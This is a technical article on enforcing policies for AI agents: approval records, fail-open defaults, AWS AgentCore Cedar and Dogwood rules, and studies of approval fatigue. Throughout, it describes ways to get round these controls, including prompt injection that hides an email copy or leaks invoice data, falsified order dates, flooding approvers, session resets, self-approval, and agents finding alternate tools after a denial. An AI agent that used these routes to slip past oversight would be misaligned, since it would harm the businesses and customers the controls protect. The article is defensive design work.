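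Arcjet's two kinds of integration have opposite defaults when its service does not answer. If a developer calls the guard function directly and gets no answer within two seconds, the function returns "ALLOW" with an error. A program that checks only for "DENY" would then pay the 900 dollars. To prevent this, the developer must also check whether the decision failed open. The framework wrappers block the tool unless the developer sets them to allow it. One company could therefore have two refund tools under the same policy, only one of which pays during an outage.

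Arcjet's *Shield WAF reference*, which covers its web firewall, also describes a design that fails open. That is reasonable for a public website because blocking every visitor during an outage usually does more harm than letting some requests through unscreened. If a retailer fails closed for payments, its refunds depend on Arcjet's service and the network between them.

The direct function also returns "ALLOW" when a required input is missing or has the wrong type, which an attacker may find easier to cause than an outage. If a customer's message gets the model to write the refund amount in words instead of as a number, and the application passes this value on, Arcjet can't complete the check. The refund tool might reject the value, but a tool that converts words to numbers would pay. Arcjet's server would reject oversized requests, which would then fail open, so its client library discards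 metadata, the optional extra information in a request, once the total exceeds 768 KiB.

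## Blocking an action until a required approval is on record

A policy engine can't make a manager look at a refund. The retailer may require a manager's decision on every refund above 500 dollars, but the manager could be on holiday or never open the message. The engine can only stop the refund from running until an approval exists. An escalation requirement, a rule that an action must go to a named person or role for a decision before it runs, therefore becomes a reason to deny:

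```
deny action X
if X belongs to a protected class
and no valid approval record exists for X
```

Here the protected class is refunds above 500 dollars. The condition "no valid approval record exists" covers every way an approval can be missing. The refund stays blocked if nobody asked the manager, or if the manager has not answered, has refused, or approved something else. A rule that denied refunds only "if a manager refused" would release the 900-dollar refund whenever the manager didn't respond.

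The enforcement point or a ticketing system usually sends the approval request to the manager, as a separate step from blocking the refund. If the request gets lost, the customer waits, but no money leaves without approval. If the company sends the request but has no denial rule, the refund goes ahead whether or not the manager approves it. A program that receives "review" or "ask" from an engine should treat it as a denial until the approval is on record.

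### From proposal to release

The 900-dollar refund goes through six steps.

1. **Proposal.** The agent proposes the refund as a tool call.
2. **Hold.** The engine finds no approval record and denies the call. The enforcement point saves the call in full.
3. **Request.** The enforcement point sends the saved call to a manager and tells the agent that a decision is pending.
4. **Record.** The manager approves, and the approval system writes a record.
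5. **Re-check.** The engine evaluates the saved call again, this time with the record among its facts.
6. **Release.** The enforcement point marks the record as used and runs the saved call.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, handles the hold by saving the tool name, the parameters, the customers or orders they refer to, and a risk assessment. The agent receives an identifier for the pending approval and an estimated waiting time, so it can work on other tasks or tell the customer about the delay. After the approval, the system resumes from the saved call, which keeps the parameters from changing in the meantime.

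The re-check is easy to leave out. In *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to business tools, approval itself triggers execution. That design is simpler, but hours may pass between the proposal and the approval, and in that time a colleague may refund the same order by phone or the order may pass the 90-day limit. A manager's approval should satisfy only the approval rule, so the engine has to evaluate all the rules again just before releasing the action.

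*Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, marks an approval as used before the tool runs, and the approval stays used even if the tool fails. If the payment service stops responding halfway, the retailer may not know whether the payment went through. A reusable approval would let the agent try again and perhaps pay twice. Under Agenra's rule, someone has to check the payment and approve a second attempt, which is slower but safer.

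A refusal should end the request and give the agent a reason it can pass on to the customer. In *OpenPort Protocol*, a refused draft becomes "canceled", and any later attempt to act on it returns an error. The agent could still propose the same refund again, and keep doing so until a busy manager gives in. The enforcement point can prevent this by merging duplicate requests and locking out an agent after several refusals.

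An approval request should expire if nobody answers it by a deadline. Without a deadline, the refund stays blocked but the request stays open, so a manager clearing their inbox on Monday might release a refund that the customer settled another way on Friday. After the deadline, the enforcement point should cancel the request and ignore late answers. It can pass the request to a second manager before cancelling it, because this changes only who decides. Some companies may prefer to let an action run if nobody objects within an hour. This lets the manager veto the action, but it is not an approval requirement, because the action can run without anyone having seen it.

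### What makes a record valid

Suppose the manager approves the 900-dollar refund and the agent then resubmits it for 9,000 dollars. The model may have misread a number or been manipulated by a customer's message. If the record contains only "refund approved", the engine finds an approval and allows the 9,000-dollar refund.

European payment rules already require the code that confirms an online payment to be tied to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply the same idea to agents. They argue that an approval protects an action only if it commits to exactly the action that runs, and only if someone who has taken over the agent can't produce the approval.

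Their gateway, ASU, writes each tool call in a standard form and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes. The manager's phone signs a message that contains this fingerprint. If the agent resubmits the call with 9,000 dollars, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gateway refuses the call. If the arguments are unchanged, the gateway runs its own stored copy of the call rather than the one the agent just sent.

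Exact arguments are one of five things the engine has to check.

| The record must establish | What the engine checks | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved, and with what authority | The approver's verified identity against today's list of managers | A manager who lost the role this morning approves the refund |
| That the approver is not the requester | The approver against the agent and the person who started the task | A clerk approves a refund that he requested himself |
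| The exact arguments | The fingerprint of the approved call against the call about to run | An approval for 900 dollars releases 9,000 |
| An expiry time | The time on the engine's own clock | An approval from March releases a refund in June |
| Single use | Whether the record is still unused | One approval pays 900 dollars twice |

The engine must check that a record is unused and mark it as used in a single database operation. Otherwise, if two copies of the refund arrive at the same moment, the engine could read the record as unused for both.

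The approver must be separate from the requester, even when the requester is an agent. *OpenPort Protocol* forbids any setup in which the agent's own credentials are enough to approve a high-risk change. A "yes" typed into the agent's chat does not meet this requirement, because the agent or anyone who has gained access to the chat could have written it. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team study in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who did not own the system.

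*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives an example of approval with weaker separation, in which an email agent asks the person who started the task to approve the draft. This is sensible for checking the wording of an email, but it would not satisfy a rule that a second person must agree. A language model also reads the agent's progress log and judges whether it is time to ask for approval, so a wrong judgement could skip the request.

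A valid approval record can still rest on a misleading request. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models decide whether to approve an email that an agent had prepared. The user had asked the agent to send a report to the user's boss, but the agent had added a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description of it, but all 15 refused when they read a card that the gateway had built from the actual call. Across a larger set of attacks, the gateway's card raised the share that the models caught from 30 to 98 percent, although they also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks. The experiment involved no human approvers, so it can't show how much the card would help a manager.

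Common agent frameworks have few built-in safeguards for approvals. Kodathala and colleagues audited the approval functions of ten frameworks and were able to test whether eight of them ran the same arguments that had been approved. Three passed, and one passed in part. In the other four, a program that resumed the paused run, or a later step in the run, could change the arguments after approval. In five frameworks, an approval worked a second time if someone restored an earlier state of the run. From their reading of the interfaces, none of the ten produces a signed record that an outsider could verify. These results apply to the built-in functions, and developers can add the missing checks.

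### Approval as a step in the agent's path

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) treats approval as an event in the agent's history. An agent's path is the list of steps it has taken so far, such as model calls, tool calls and requests to other agents. Before each new step, a policy engine evaluates a set of policies. Each policy takes the agent's identity, the path, the proposed step and some facts shared by all the organisation's agents, and returns the probability that the step would break the policy.

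Their approval policy returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and its path contains no "Human_Approval" step. Otherwise it returns 0. The engine combines the results of all policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose two other policies return 0.2 and 0.3. Without an approval, the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0 = 1, the highest possible value. With one, it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.44. A missing approval therefore sets the score to 1 regardless of what the other policies return.

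The engine turns the score into one of three outcomes. "Pass" lets the action run, "steer" pauses it and may ask a person for approval, and "block" ends the task. But a missing approval and a breach of a flat prohibition, such as the barrier between a bank's advisers and its traders, both give a score of 1. The engine can't tell from the score alone whether to ask a manager or end the task, so an implementation also has to check which policy produced the score.

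The policy checks only whether an approval step exists. To save time, the engine can reduce the path to a few values, including a yes or no for whether approval has occurred. The manager's approval of $900 would then also satisfy the policy for a $9,000 refund later in the same task, or for an unrelated email. A company using this policy would need to add the checks on approver, arguments, expiry and single use.

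The check runs in an engine outside the agent, and the engine adds the person's decision to the path. In the version built by Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work, agents call the engine before each step. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance "voluntary" when an agent can skip that call, and say that only an engine the agent can't avoid gives verifiable guarantees. If the engine is unavailable, they want a timeout to block the action wherever regulation requires the guarantee. They report no experiments, so nobody has yet measured how often the approval policy would stop a harmful action or delay a harmless one.

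### Evidence, and a third outcome

A manager who receives a refund request without supporting documents has to find out whether the refund is justified. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes an engine that also checks the supporting documents. In the paper's example, an agent tries to put a new software version into live use, and the policy might require an approved change ticket, test results and a plan for undoing the change. Each requirement calls for a specific type of document, so ten other documents can't replace a missing ticket. A small trained model scores every document on features such as its source, date and signature, and the engine accepts those that score above a threshold.

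The engine then returns the first of these outcomes that applies:

- "Deny", if any matching rule forbids the action.
- "Review", if a matching rule requires a person's decision, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches.
- "Allow", in all other cases.

An action that no rule covers goes to a person for review, whereas default deny would block it. Both keep the action from running automatically, but a reviewer can notice that a rule is missing.

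The new software version goes to review even when all three documents are in order. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues reason that documents can show that the preparations are complete, but a person still has to accept responsibility for the change. Under their formula, a rule that requires review returns "review" whatever the evidence, so submitting a manager's approval as another document would not change the result. The system the reviewer works in therefore has to release the action itself. That system also writes the approval record, and it is part of the trusted computing base because the engine does not check afterwards whether the right person approved the right arguments.

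VeriWeave runs as a separate web service between the agents and their tools. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested it on 60,000 computer-generated cases, where it gave the expected answer in 98.9 percent and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. The generator used the same ideas about evidence and review as the engine, so the result mainly confirms that the engine does what its designers intended. The system wrongly allowed 8.9 percent of all cases when they removed the human-review rule, and 28.7 percent when they removed the evidence check.

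In a second test, two people independently judged 150 constructed scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. They agreed on every case, so the scenarios were probably clearer than many that a company meets in practice. VeriWeave again allowed nothing that they would have stopped. But it sent 50 cases to review, and they would have allowed 30 of those outright. If a company saw the same proportion, three of every five review requests to its managers would be unnecessary. Neither test included a person approving or refusing a live request.

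### A pause in the agent's own program

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules in CUGA, IBM's open-source agent for office work. The agent writes short programs that call tools. The system scans each program for tools on a sensitive list and, if it finds one, pauses until a person confirms. In the paper's demonstration, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and a first filter blocks the request. When the user rephrases the request to get past the filter, the agent writes code to delete the database, and the approval rule stops the code before it runs.

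Scanning a program's code before it runs can show which tools it may use, but not always the amounts it will pass to them. If the program looks up an order's total and passes it to the refund tool, the manager approving the refund sees only a variable name, and might expect 900 dollars when the program will compute 9,000. A scan for tool names would also miss a name the program assembles while it runs. Checking the actual tool call avoids both problems, because the tool and the amount are fixed by then.

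The approval rule runs outside the model's reasoning but inside the agent's own program, so that program is part of the trusted computing base. The paused program continues once a person confirms, so the program that needs the approval also keeps track of it. Operators can set CUGA to approve automatically, which may be useful in testing but in live use would produce approvals that no person gave.

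Shlomov and colleagues found that switching on the rules raised the agent's task completion rate by 15 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. In the part of the experiment for which they list the rules, all five give the agent instructions or warnings about tools, and none requires approval. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether the approval pause catches harmful actions.

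### People approve without reading

IMDA's worry about tired approvers is also the main objection to approval requirements. If approvers stop reading the requests, a system can meet every condition in the table above and still allow almost any action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Nearly all of those commands may have been safe, so the figure doesn't show how well people catch dangerous ones. In a test described in a blog post by Hyrax, people reviewed 1,053 dangerous commands and stopped 143 of them, or 13.6 percent. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with what Anthropic calls approval fatigue. An automated classifier stopped 89 percent of the same commands, but that rate doesn't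 show how many safe commands it blocked, and Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making automated review the default.

Smaller studies have similar findings. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they choose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Besides fatigue, people may keep approving out of habit or because they have a deadline, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

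Most of this evidence comes from programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on actions one at a time approved 40 percent of these seven. Some of the approvals may have been deliberate, since 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But about a third also let it read private messages.

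An attacker can exploit this weakness by using a compromised agent to flood a manager with requests, one of which may be approved. Kodathala and colleagues tested seven framework approval functions and found that none limited the number of requests within a run. Their own gateway has limits, but flooding still succeeded in 45 to 60 percent of trials with a simulated human approver.

### Fewer requests, better requests, or none

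One response is to ask for approval less often. If past decisions show that managers have approved nearly every refund between 500 and 700 dollars, the retailer could raise the limit to 700. It could also track the number of unnecessary reviews, the waiting time and the load on each reviewer, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest. They warn that an overloaded team may start to bypass the check or approve requests mechanically.

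But cutting the number of requests is not enough. Yan let one group set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but the group's rate of blocking the seven unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided every case. The group had put off most of its decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and when the prompts came, participants approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions. The approval rates aren't fully comparable, because people who chose "never" saw no prompt for those actions, but the lower rate of blocking still shows that fewer prompts did not make this group more protective.

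The content of an approval request may matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so an approver who sees only this call cannot notice the problem. In the study, 80 volunteers each made 12 such decisions, with one of four displays.

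| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

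Participants approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, so arranging the facts well may matter less than including them. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than a manager would normally see, and people who expect trouble probably read more closely. Even so, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best display. At 33 seconds per request, a manager would also need almost an hour to review 100 requests.

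A company can also have a model review the requests, as Anthropic now does by default for many Claude Code users. The automated approvers in the experiment by Kodathala and colleagues were only as good as the text they read, so a model, like a manager, needs a description that the agent didn't write. If a rule requires a manager's approval, the model can filter or sort the requests, but its approval can't replace the manager's.

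Some actions are best denied automatically, without asking anyone for approval. If the engine forbids any refund above the price of the order, a tired manager can't mistakenly approve a 9,000-dollar refund on a 900-dollar order, and an attacker gains nothing by asking repeatedly. The engine returns the denial to the agent, as the Sapien system does, and the agent can then propose the correct amount.

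Outright denial also has drawbacks. A customer may deserve more than the price of the order, for instance after paying for a repair, and the company then needs a way to pay that doesn't go through the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when they are denied permission. If the retailer forbids the large refund but leaves store credit open, the agent may offer 9,000 dollars in credit, so the prohibition has to cover the effect, whichever tool the agent uses.

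### Proof of approval and proof of attention

A signed record can prove that an approval took place. With ASU, anyone who has the manager's public key can verify that the manager's device signed the fingerprint of this refund. The signature does not prove that the manager saw the amount, because the phone signs the fingerprint without displaying the refund's details. Kodathala and colleagues therefore have to assume that the page showing the request shows it accurately. Even then, there is no proof that the manager read the request or thought about it.

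Companies can only collect indirect evidence of whether approvers are paying attention. If people notice less after dozens of prompts, the engine could reject an approval from anyone who has already decided 30 requests that day and send the request to a colleague. This rule is easy to write because the approval system can count decisions. None of the studies above tested such a limit, so the number would be a guess at first.

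The approval history also helps, but it is ambiguous. A manager who approved all of last month's 400 requests may have received only good ones or may have read none of them. The retailer can also test the manager with planted errors, as with an overseer under Article 14, provided the enforcement point never pays the planted refunds. From the results, the retailer could judge how much weight this manager's approvals deserve in general, but not whether the manager considered the 900-dollar refund.

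## Amazon AgentCore Policy: checks at the gateway to an agent's tools

Companies that use OPA have to build or buy their own enforcement point. AWS sells the engine and the enforcement point together as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. An agent on the platform can reach its tools through AgentCore Gateway, a server that forwards calls to them. The calls use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing and calling tools. If the operator attaches a policy engine, the gateway checks each call against the rules before forwarding it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the full release to 3 March 2026.

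In the retailer's case, the agent's program sends the refund call to the gateway, which passes it to the refund tool only if the engine allows it. Because the gateway delivers the call, the program can't ignore a denial the way it could with OPA. This holds only while the gateway is enforcing the engine's decisions. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes another mode, LOG_ONLY, in which the engine records what it would have decided but the call goes ahead anyway. Operators use this mode to test rules, and the gateway won't block any calls until they switch it back to enforcing.

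### Deciding a refund on day 95

AWS developed the rule language, Cedar, and later contributed it to the CNCF. Each Cedar rule begins with "permit" or "forbid" and specifies who is acting, which action they want and on which resource. A "when" clause adds conditions that must hold for the rule to apply, and an "unless" clause adds exceptions. AWS gives two rules for refunds, shortened here:

```
// small refunds
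permit (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };

// old orders
forbid (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
       < context.system.now };
```

The prohibition adds 90 days to the order date and applies if the result lies in the past.

Suppose the agent proposes a $420 refund 95 days after the order. The permission applies because the amount is under $500, but the prohibition also applies because the 90-day limit has passed. In Cedar, one matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions, so the engine denies the refund. It would allow the same refund on day 30. It would deny a $600 refund on day 30, even though no prohibition applies, because no permission applies either and Cedar denies by default.

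An exception to a prohibition does not grant permission, though it is easy to misread it that way. If the retailer forbids refunds on old orders "unless the customer is Platinum", the prohibition doesn't apply to Platinum customers, but their refunds still need a rule that permits them. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that a "forbid" rule can never produce an allow decision, whatever its exceptions.

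### Why Cedar leaves out loops and memory

Cedar rules can't contain loops or keep state between requests. Each rule is a fixed set of comparisons on one request, so the engine always reaches an answer, usually in time proportional to the size of the input.

These restrictions also make it possible to prove things about a rule. If rules could use loops, the number of steps to analyse could depend on the input, and if they had memory, the answer to a request could depend on everything that came before it. A program called Cedar Analysis turns the rules into logical formulas and works out whether any possible request would satisfy them. It can cover every request that the tools' declared parameters allow, while ordinary tests, such as the twelve for Darapaneni and colleagues' Rego policy, each check one input.

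In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds when the customer's tier equals "Gold" and also equals "Platinum". The author meant "or", and because no customer has two tiers, the rule can never permit anything. Somebody will probably complain when legitimate refunds are blocked, but the same mistake in a prohibition would disable the protection without any visible sign. The analysis is therefore more valuable for prohibitions.

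The analysis also finds conditions that are always true, such as an order quantity that is either at least 100 or below 100. It can also compare rules to find conflicts between ones that look reasonable alone. For example, if one rule allows Gold customers refunds below 100 dollars and another forbids refunds below 500 dollars for Gold and Platinum customers, Gold customers get no refunds at all.

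Edits are harder to judge by eye. One AWS rule permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 units, unless they include limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception so that it applies only if the order includes limited-edition products and exceeds 200 units. The rule now permits more discounts because the exception covers fewer orders, even though the longer condition looks stricter. The engine now grants the discount on limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 units, such as an order for 73 units of one product, which it would have refused before the edit.

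Cedar Analysis compares the old and new rules and reports the discount action as "more permissive" and the refund action as "equivalent". It can't determine whether the change was a mistake, because a retailer with too much limited-edition stock might want it. AWS publishes the comparison as an open-source command-line tool, so a team can run it on every proposed change and ask a person to approve any that permits more.

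AWS says that attaching rules to a gateway fails if the analysis finds a logical error. However, operators can choose to ignore findings. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, used that setting to install a rule that permits every action, intending separate prohibitions to block harmful requests. The permit-all rule also removed the protection of default deny.

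### Hiding tools that the agent can't use

Before calling any tools, an agent requests a list of them from the gateway. The policy engine has the caller's identity but not the arguments of any later call, so it evaluates the rules with the arguments left open, a technique called partial evaluation. If no arguments could lead to an allow decision, the gateway leaves the tool off the list.

For example, one of AWS's sample rules lets only a user named John process refunds. If no other rule permits refunds, an agent working for anyone else won't see the refund tool. John's agent will see the tool even though a 900-dollar refund would fail, because smaller refunds would pass.

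Hiding a tool from an agent mainly prevents calls that can't succeed. The security comes from the gateway's check, which would deny a call to the tool even if the model found its name in a customer's message or an old manual. AWS overstates the benefit when it says that hiding tools removes a whole class of risk because a model can't try to use a tool it doesn't know exists.

### From plain language to a rule

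Managers and lawyers who know what a rule should achieve often can't write Cedar. AgentCore lets them describe it in plain language, and a language model drafts the Cedar version. Two automatic checks follow:

1. AgentCore generates a schema, a list of the available tools and the types of their parameters, and checks the draft against it. If the draft refers to "refundTotal" but the tool's parameter is "refundAmount", the draft fails.
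2. Cedar Analysis looks for drafts that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.

The system uses the errors to guide the model's corrections. AWS reports that this loop makes the translations significantly more accurate, but gives no figure.

A draft rule can pass both checks and still differ from what its author wanted, because the schema check only compares the rule with the tools and the analysis only looks for logical faults in it. In an example from AWS's documentation, *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement limits refunds to 500 dollars "or less", but the Cedar rule requires an amount below 500, so it would deny a refund of exactly 500 dollars. Neither check would catch this, because the rule refers to a real parameter and permits some refunds but not others.

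Larger misunderstandings can pass in the same way. "No more than 500 dollars per order" could become a limit on each request, which would allow two refunds of 450 dollars on the same order. "Within 90 days" could run from the order or from delivery. The author can catch many such errors by writing down a few requests and their correct answers before seeing the draft, especially cases at the limits, such as a refund of exactly 500 dollars, a request on day 90, or a second refund on the same order. Others turn up when someone runs the rule on real traffic in LOG_ONLY mode and reads the log.

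### Arguments that define the action, and arguments that assert a fact

The policy engine runs outside the application, but some of its input comes from the model. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, facts about the user, such as the customer's tier, come from the signed login token, while the tool's arguments come from the tool call, which the model writes.

In AWS's refund example, the order date is one of these arguments. The customer on day 95 could write, "I ordered this last week," and the model could copy that date into the call. The prohibition would no longer apply, and the tool would pay the $420. This could also happen by accident if the model misread a date on an invoice.

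The model also supplies the refund amount, but that amount determines what the tool does, because the tool pays the amount the engine checked. The order date is a fact about a past event, so writing a different date in the call changes the engine's input but not when the order was placed.

The same test works for other rules. AWS's bulk discount rule reads the product types and the quantity. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (AWS, 2026) describes a private bank's trading agent. Its rule against certain sales at a loss reads the profit from the agent's call.

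| Argument | What it does | Result of a false value |
|---|---|---|
| Refund amount | Defines the action | The tool pays the amount that the engine checked |
| Order date | Asserts a fact | An old order passes as a recent one |
| Product types in an existing order | Asserts a fact | A limited-edition order gets the discount |
| Quantity, if the tool places the order | Defines the action | The customer receives the quantity that the engine checked |
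| Quantity, if the order already exists | Asserts a fact | A small order gets the bulk discount |
| Profit on a sale of shares | Asserts a fact | A loss passes as a profit |

The quantity appears twice because the answer depends on what the tool does with it. Somebody has to read the tool's code to find out, because the schema specifies only that the quantity is a whole number. AWS argues that Cedar restricts the model's arguments to allowed values, but when an argument asserts a fact, an allowed value can still be false.

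The rule in the date example might also fail the schema check on a real gateway, because the schema page maps text, whole numbers, decimals and true-or-false values to Cedar types but lists no date type. The retailer could have the agent send the order's age in days as a whole number, but that number would still come from the model.

### Getting the fact from somewhere else

The simplest remedy is for the refund tool to look up the order date and refuse old orders itself, but this puts the 90-day rule back into the tool's code, which the central engine was meant to avoid. A signed token works well for facts about the user, such as a tier or role, but poorly for order dates, because a customer may have dozens of orders and place another after logging in.

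A newer option is to compare a tool call's argument with what an earlier call returned. Plain Cedar can't do this because it evaluates only the current request. In 2026 AWS added Dogwood, an open-source language that accepts all Cedar rules and adds conditions on earlier events in the same session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that lets an agent transfer money only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the last hour.

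The retailer could require an order lookup and permit a refund only if the order number and date in the refund request both match what the lookup returned. Matching the date alone would not be enough, since the agent could look up a newer order and use its date. With both fields matched, the retailer has to trust the order database and the lookup tool for the date instead of the model.

The comparison has to use the earlier tool's output. AWS's bank example is meant to ensure that the agent trades only in a portfolio that the client lookup returned. But the printed rule compares the profile number in the trade call with the one in the lookup's arguments, and it doesn't check the portfolio number. The agent wrote both profile numbers, so a match shows only that the agent was consistent.

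### Whether a rule can require human approval

AgentCore's engine returns only "allow" or "deny" and doesn't contact anyone for review. With Cedar alone, a rule could look for an approval only in the tool call's arguments, where the agent could invent one. Dogwood lets a rule deny an action until the session's history contains an approval.

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example in which an agent may sell shares only if an approval tool returned "approved" within the last hour for the same stock and the same number of shares. For the 900-dollar refund, the steps would be:

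1. The agent calls an approval tool with the order number and the amount.
2. The tool asks a manager and returns the answer.
3. The gateway records the tool's answer in the session's history.
4. The agent calls the refund tool.
5. The engine looks for an approval with the same order number and amount, and denies the refund if it finds none.

The retailer has to build the approval tool and write a rule that permits the agent to call it. Without that rule, the gateway would deny the call and record it as an error, so the refund rule would never find an approval.

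This arrangement meets some of the conditions for a valid approval record well. The rule can match every relevant argument, so an approval for 900 dollars doesn't cover 9,000. It can also set an expiry time of up to 24 hours.

The approver's identity is harder to check. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that a gateway that requires login keeps a separate history for each user, even if two users supply the same session number. If a manager approved the refund under her own login, the rule for the customer's session would have no access to that record. The approval has to arrive as a tool's answer inside the customer's session. The tool could include the manager's name for the rule to check, but the engine can't verify that the name is correct or that the tool asked a real manager. Dogwood can count approvals but can't verify that they came from different people, so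 counting them would not satisfy the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches.

An approval meant for a single use could also be used twice. AWS's pattern permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval. If the agent sends a second refund while the first is still running, no refund has completed yet, so both could pass. The gateway records a failed refund as an error, which leaves the approval unused. If a refund times out after the payment has gone through, a retry could therefore pay the customer twice. Agenra avoids this by using up the approval before the refund runs. On AgentCore, the retailer would need the payment service to reject a second payment for the same approval.

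### An approval rule that doesn't bind

The bank example shows how an approval rule can fail even though the engine works correctly. The bank wants an adviser to approve each trade over 25,000 dollars. AWS's rule for this checks for an earlier call to an approval tool with the status "approved" in its input. The agent writes that input, so if it is allowed to call the tool, it can approve its own trade. AWS's rule for selling shares avoids this by checking the output instead. The bank's rule also doesn't compare the approved trade with the one about to run, so an approval for one company's shares could allow a purchase of another's.

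A third problem is how the rules combine. Several permit trades, each under its own condition, and none forbids them. One permits a trade if the agent fetched a market price within the last 30 seconds. Suppose the agent fetches a price and then proposes a 30,000-dollar trade that nobody has approved. The approval rule doesn't permit the trade, but the price rule does, and Cedar requires only one permission when no rule forbids the action. The post says a trade goes ahead "if all policies permit", but AWS documents the evaluation differently elsewhere.

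The approval requirement therefore belongs in a prohibition, as in the stadium's case. For the retailer, it would look like this in outline:

```
forbid refund
when the amount is above 500 dollars
unless the approval tool returned "approved"
    for this order and this amount
    within the last hour
```

The retailer also needs a permission for refunds above 500 dollars, since the prohibition's exception doesn't grant one.

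This rule also holds if the history disappears. The calling program chooses the session number, and a new number starts an empty history, so the engine finds no approval and blocks the refund. AWS warns that a determined caller can reset a spending limit by starting a new session, because the empty history shows no spending. If the retailer caps refunds at 500 dollars per session, an attacker who controls the session number can request 450 dollars in one session and 450 in the next.

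When the agent runs on AgentCore's own hosting service, a signed token carries the session number from the first request onward, and the agent's code can't change that number. But the program that sends the first request chooses the number, so any per-session limit depends on that program being trustworthy.

### Scores from a classifier

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that rules can also use scores from Guardrails, a set of classifiers that check text for violent content, prompt injection attempts, personal data and similar categories. For example, a rule can forbid a request if its violence score exceeds 0.2.

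The comparison with 0.2 is exact, but the score may vary. Jinno sent the same threat in Japanese four times, and the gateway blocked it only three times, probably because the score moved around the threshold. An auditor who repeats a request might therefore get a different decision under the same rules. A score works better as an extra reason to deny than as the only condition for a payment, because the classifier will sometimes miss an attack. When the gateway couldn't compute a score for one of Jinno's targets, it failed closed and denied even harmless requests.

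Rules can also use these classifiers to check a response and withhold it. In Jinno's test, the gateway withheld replies that contained an email address. It also rejected all replies that the agent sent piece by piece while writing them, as many chat programs do, because it couldn't evaluate them. Such rules can catch some problems in ordinary text, but none of the listed categories would recognise an unauthorised promise of a 900-dollar refund.

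### Calls that never reach the gateway

AWS's claim that agents can't bypass the rules, whatever they do and whatever bugs their code contains, is true only of calls that go through the gateway. If the nightly job sends a refund straight to the payment service, the engine doesn't check it. As with any external engine, the retailer has to close such routes, here by giving the payment credentials only to the refund tool behind the gateway and making that tool refuse other callers.

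The gateway also can't check what a tool does after receiving a call. The engine can check an order number and an amount if the tool takes them as separate fields, but it can check very little if the tool takes an entire database query as one piece of text. According to AWS's *Limitations*, Cedar can match text only with simple wildcards, so it would be hard to write a rule that distinguishes a 149-dollar refund from a 10,000-dollar one inside a query.

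Rules that use the session's history cover fewer cases than plain Cedar rules. They work only if the gateway and its tools are in the same AWS account and region. If a request passes through a server the company runs itself, that server must forward AWS's identity token, or the rules don't apply to the later steps.

The retailer must also trust AWS's gateway and engine, the identity provider that signs the login tokens, and every administrator who can edit the rules or select LOG_ONLY. A mistake by one of these administrators affects every agent behind the gateway.

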